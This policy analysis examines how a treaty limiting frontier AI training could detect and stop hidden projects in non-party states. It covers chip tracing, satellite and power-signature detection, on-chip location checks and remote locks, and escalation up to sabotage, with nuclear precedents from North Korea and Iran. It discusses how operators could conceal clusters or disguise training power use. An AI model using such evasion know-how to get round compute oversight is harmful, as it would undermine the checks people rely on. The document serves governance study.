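Sales records are a good starting point for finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But an owner's name doesn't reveal where the chips are, and a manufacturer outside the regime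 has no duty to share its records.

Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers used satellite images, building permits and other public sources to track 13 large American data centres. These held about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, but their owners were not trying to hide them.

Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings when seen from above. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air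 conditioning. In a test, a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

The table gives the time each cluster would need to exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, at 40% of top speed.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding it by satellite, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
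| 100,000 | 100-130 MW | 7 hours | Very high |
| 10,000 | 10-13 MW | 3 days | High |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 29 days | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 292 days | Close to none |

A concealed site must still release heat, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared images particularly promising. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that satellites would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. A government could also avoid drawing power from the public grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

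Electricity records could also help reveal data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Members would need the local utility's help to get the records, or would have to steal them.

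Informants may be the best way to find small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 H100s, because even a secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers. Under their draft, members would offer informants and their families asylum and help with getting out, but an informant in a non-party state would have no legal protection before leaving it. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme suggests that informants can reveal what satellites miss. Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

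### How likely detection is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on one study using public data. Intelligence services may do better.

Whether members can find a project in a state that has not joined depends on the regime's computing limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a maximum, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, and members would probably find a site that large. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP within a month takes about 1,000 H100s, which they would probably miss.

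In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China attempts a secret project after agreeing with the United States to slow down. According to a passage that a reader quoted on the group's blog, the project has a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. The reader objected that China might consider the attempt worthwhile anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the project failed. The estimate also concerns a member that cheats, whose declared sites are open to inspection, and a state that had not joined would have more freedom to hide a project.

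For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for about a 90% chance of detecting when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). That target works best for material that inspectors have already measured. Nobody has a comparable figure for data centres that inspectors have never visited.

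Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is being used for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise training from a site's power use, even when the operator tried to disguise it. The method checks five-minute windows, with a threshold that falsely flags 1% of them when no training is under way. The best-disguised runs still triggered several times as many alarms. If they triggered alarms in 3% of the 288 windows in a day, a training site would produce about 9 alarms a day, compared with about 3 at a site without training. The count at a site without training normally varies by less than 2 from day to day, so a few days of monitoring would usually be enough to distinguish the two. Most disguises failed, and those that helped made training slower or less effective.

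Power monitoring is promising for member states, which can install meters at each other's data centres. To use it on a state that has not joined, they would need detailed power readings from a site they cannot enter.

A small error rate also matters more when members cannot inspect the sites that a test flags. If 5 out of 1,000 large data centres were running forbidden training, a test that caught 95% of them and falsely flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Inspectors could identify the false alarms in a week, but a government that chose sabotage targets from the flagged sites without inspecting them would be wrong about two times out of three.

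### Tools built into chips

Members could also build controls into the chips they sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such controls by how ready they are and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready.

A location check can work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would be enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing. Owners of chips already sold would have to install new software, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners who want to evade the check can decline to.

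Cloud companies already keep basic records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Programs can recognise training from such data with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has shown that they work against operators who disguise their activity. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, so a hostile owner could probably tamper with them.

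A remote lock would give members the most power. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of tiny circuits on the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the issuer provides a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would account for about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Members could disable chips in a non-party state by withholding new licences.

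Buyers would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the locks at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors take apart one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 - 0.999ⁿ,

or 63% for 1,000 devices but only 10% for 100. Other checks would have to catch small batches.

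None of these tools affects chips that an outsider already has or makes itself, and locks would give it another reason to prefer domestic chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions. Nvidia said it did not.

Reliable on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, or five and a half to eight years in total, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, clusters too small for MIRI's draft to monitor could by then train models that take 10^24 FLOP today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that algorithmic progress will eventually put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. Chip controls could postpone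 that danger, but only if most of the chips available to outsiders had them.

### The escalation ladder

Article XII of MIRI's draft sets out what members may do if they have credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a member could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

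The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, to spare civilians where practical, and to end once the threat has gone. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but either the United States or China could block a finding against itself because the council needs both to agree.

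The table applies four tests to each step.

| Response | Is it lawful? | Could members use it against a nuclear power? | If they have the wrong target | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Usually, within the limits of trade treaties | Yes, but a large economy can retaliate | They can lift the sanctions | Small |
| Denying chips and parts | Yes, for members' own exports | Yes | They can resume sales | Encourages domestic production |
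| Cyber sabotage | Usually not | Yes, especially if they can deny it | The damage may spread | Pushes projects into isolated networks |
| Seizing chips | Yes, on a member's own territory | Only outside its territory | They can return the chips | Encourages hiding |
| Armed attack | Only in self-defence or with Security Council approval | At the risk of nuclear war | They cannot undo it | Strong reason to hide and hurry |

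The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model doesn't easily count as an armed attack or an imminent one. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the closest precedent. Israel called it self-defence, and the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

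*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that member states recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.

Such a clause could change how members treat one another, since they would have agreed not to object, but it could not remove the target's rights under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties under Article 103. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, the Council might do so against a small state, provided no other permanent member vetoed the resolution. The United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself.

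Supporters of Article XII argue that governments would attack anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that written limits would make such attacks less dangerous. MIRI presents the whole agreement as a way to avert such conflicts by offering alternatives to force. But a government could also cite a written right to attack, along with weak evidence of an AI project, to justify a strike it wanted for other reasons.

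A government may sincerely rely on evidence that is wrong. In 1998, the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that it suspected of involvement in chemical weapons, and the evidence later proved weak. A data centre is harder to judge from outside than a factory, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or forecast the weather.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors and intelligence agencies had detected a small violation within a year, but they could not force North Korea to grant access.

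The United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994. It held back largely because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. Instead, the two governments agreed that North Korea would stop producing plutonium in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than any delay that sanctions or sabotage has been shown to achieve. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb.

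North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions followed. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council extended them to coal and textile exports and most oil imports, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. Its weapons programme continued, and by 2025 it had tested six devices and probably had about 50 warheads. It had also found other income, including about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency that the FBI says it stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. International monitoring has weakened because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of sanctions experts in 2024.

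The United States reportedly tried to sabotage North Korea's enrichment program in about 2010 by infecting its computers, but could not reach them because the country keeps its networks so isolated. Satellite surveillance was also incomplete. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges that no foreign government had publicly identified, even though it was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched sites in the world.

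### Iran

Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while hiding parts of its nuclear programme. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Intelligence services and informants found these sites before inspectors did, but once the IAEA had access, it measured Iran's uranium closely for years.

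The Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, more than four years after the Natanz revelation. The strongest measures came in 2012, when American and European restrictions roughly halved Iran's oil exports. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal that lengthened the time it would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Both the sanctions and the offer to lift them contributed to that result. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits.

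Sabotage produced shorter delays. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

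Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The attack damaged the centrifuges, but it also left the outside world with little reliable knowledge of the programme. UN sanctions returned that September.

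The delay satisfied the attackers only briefly. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, much larger campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. When a ceasefire began in April, inspectors had still not confirmed where the uranium was.

Iran had no known nuclear weapon by then, more than 23 years after the discovery of Natanz. Force and sabotage do not explain most of those years. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003, and its leaders may have preferred to stay just short of a bomb. North Korea built a bomb and has not suffered a comparable attack. Governments planning a secret AI project could conclude that the safest course is to finish before anyone can stop them.

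### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would stop one another's most dangerous projects even without a treaty. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone. The threatened states would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres and, if necessary, bomb them or their power supplies. Knowing this, no state would race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

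A regime would need much less from states that have not joined if fear of sabotage made them hold back anyway. This would work only if rivals noticed a state's project in time, could damage it badly enough, and were willing to risk retaliation.

Damaging data centres may be the easiest of these options for a capable state. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found sabotage could take American data centres offline for months. China also makes many of the generators and transformers needed for repairs and could delay their delivery. But developers can copy a model's weights and code to another site in hours, so destroying one data centre would delay a project without erasing its results.

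Willingness is more doubtful when the target has nuclear weapons. Let q be the probability that the rival's project would ruin the attacker's country, s the probability that an attack would prevent this, and r the probability that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the government considers the two disasters equally bad, attacking makes sense only if

s × q > r.

A government that puts q at 10% and s at 50% should attack only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 5%. Since most attacks would only delay a project, s may be much lower. Cyber sabotage is less likely to start a war than bombing, but it also does less lasting damage, and a careful operator can disconnect its most important machines from outside networks.

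States would also struggle to know when to attack. AI models improve gradually, with no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch, and nobody knows which one will be able to build its own successors. A state would risk a war over a harmless model if it attacked early, but might act too late if it waited. The developer would have a strong reason to hide its progress and finish before its rivals were sure.

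Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making deterrence more stable by announcing in advance what would trigger each response and by building data centres far from cities. States could also agree to leave their data centres open to disruption, or give one another off-switches. A treaty could require its members to do this, but a state that had not joined and feared sabotage would more likely build its data centre under a mountain.

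### Speed, visibility and the number of actors

Governments had years to deal with the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after its enrichment site at Natanz became public. An AI training run takes months, and a company can build a frontier data centre in about four months. Members that wanted sanctions to affect an AI project would have to agree on them before finding it.

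A frontier AI project is easier to detect than an enrichment plant because it uses far more power. Running 100,000 H100s takes more than 100 megawatts, while a plant that makes enough uranium for about one bomb a year needs well under one. But inspectors can learn from uranium particles what happened in a building years earlier, and a finished training run leaves no physical residue. If the developer has deleted its logs and moved the weights, an inspector who arrives afterwards may find only ordinary servers. AI development also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismometers can detect on the other side of the world.

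The number of possible targets may be the biggest obstacle to stopping projects in states that have not joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only governments have ever built them, but companies, universities and volunteer networks can all train AI models, sometimes with chips in several countries. Sanctions on a government may not change the behaviour of a company it barely controls, and an attack on a rented data centre would also harm the host country and the data centre's other customers. If dangerous training needs 100,000 chips, members might only have to watch a few governments and large companies, but if it needs 1,000, they would have to watch thousands of organisations, most of them in countries that have threatened no one.
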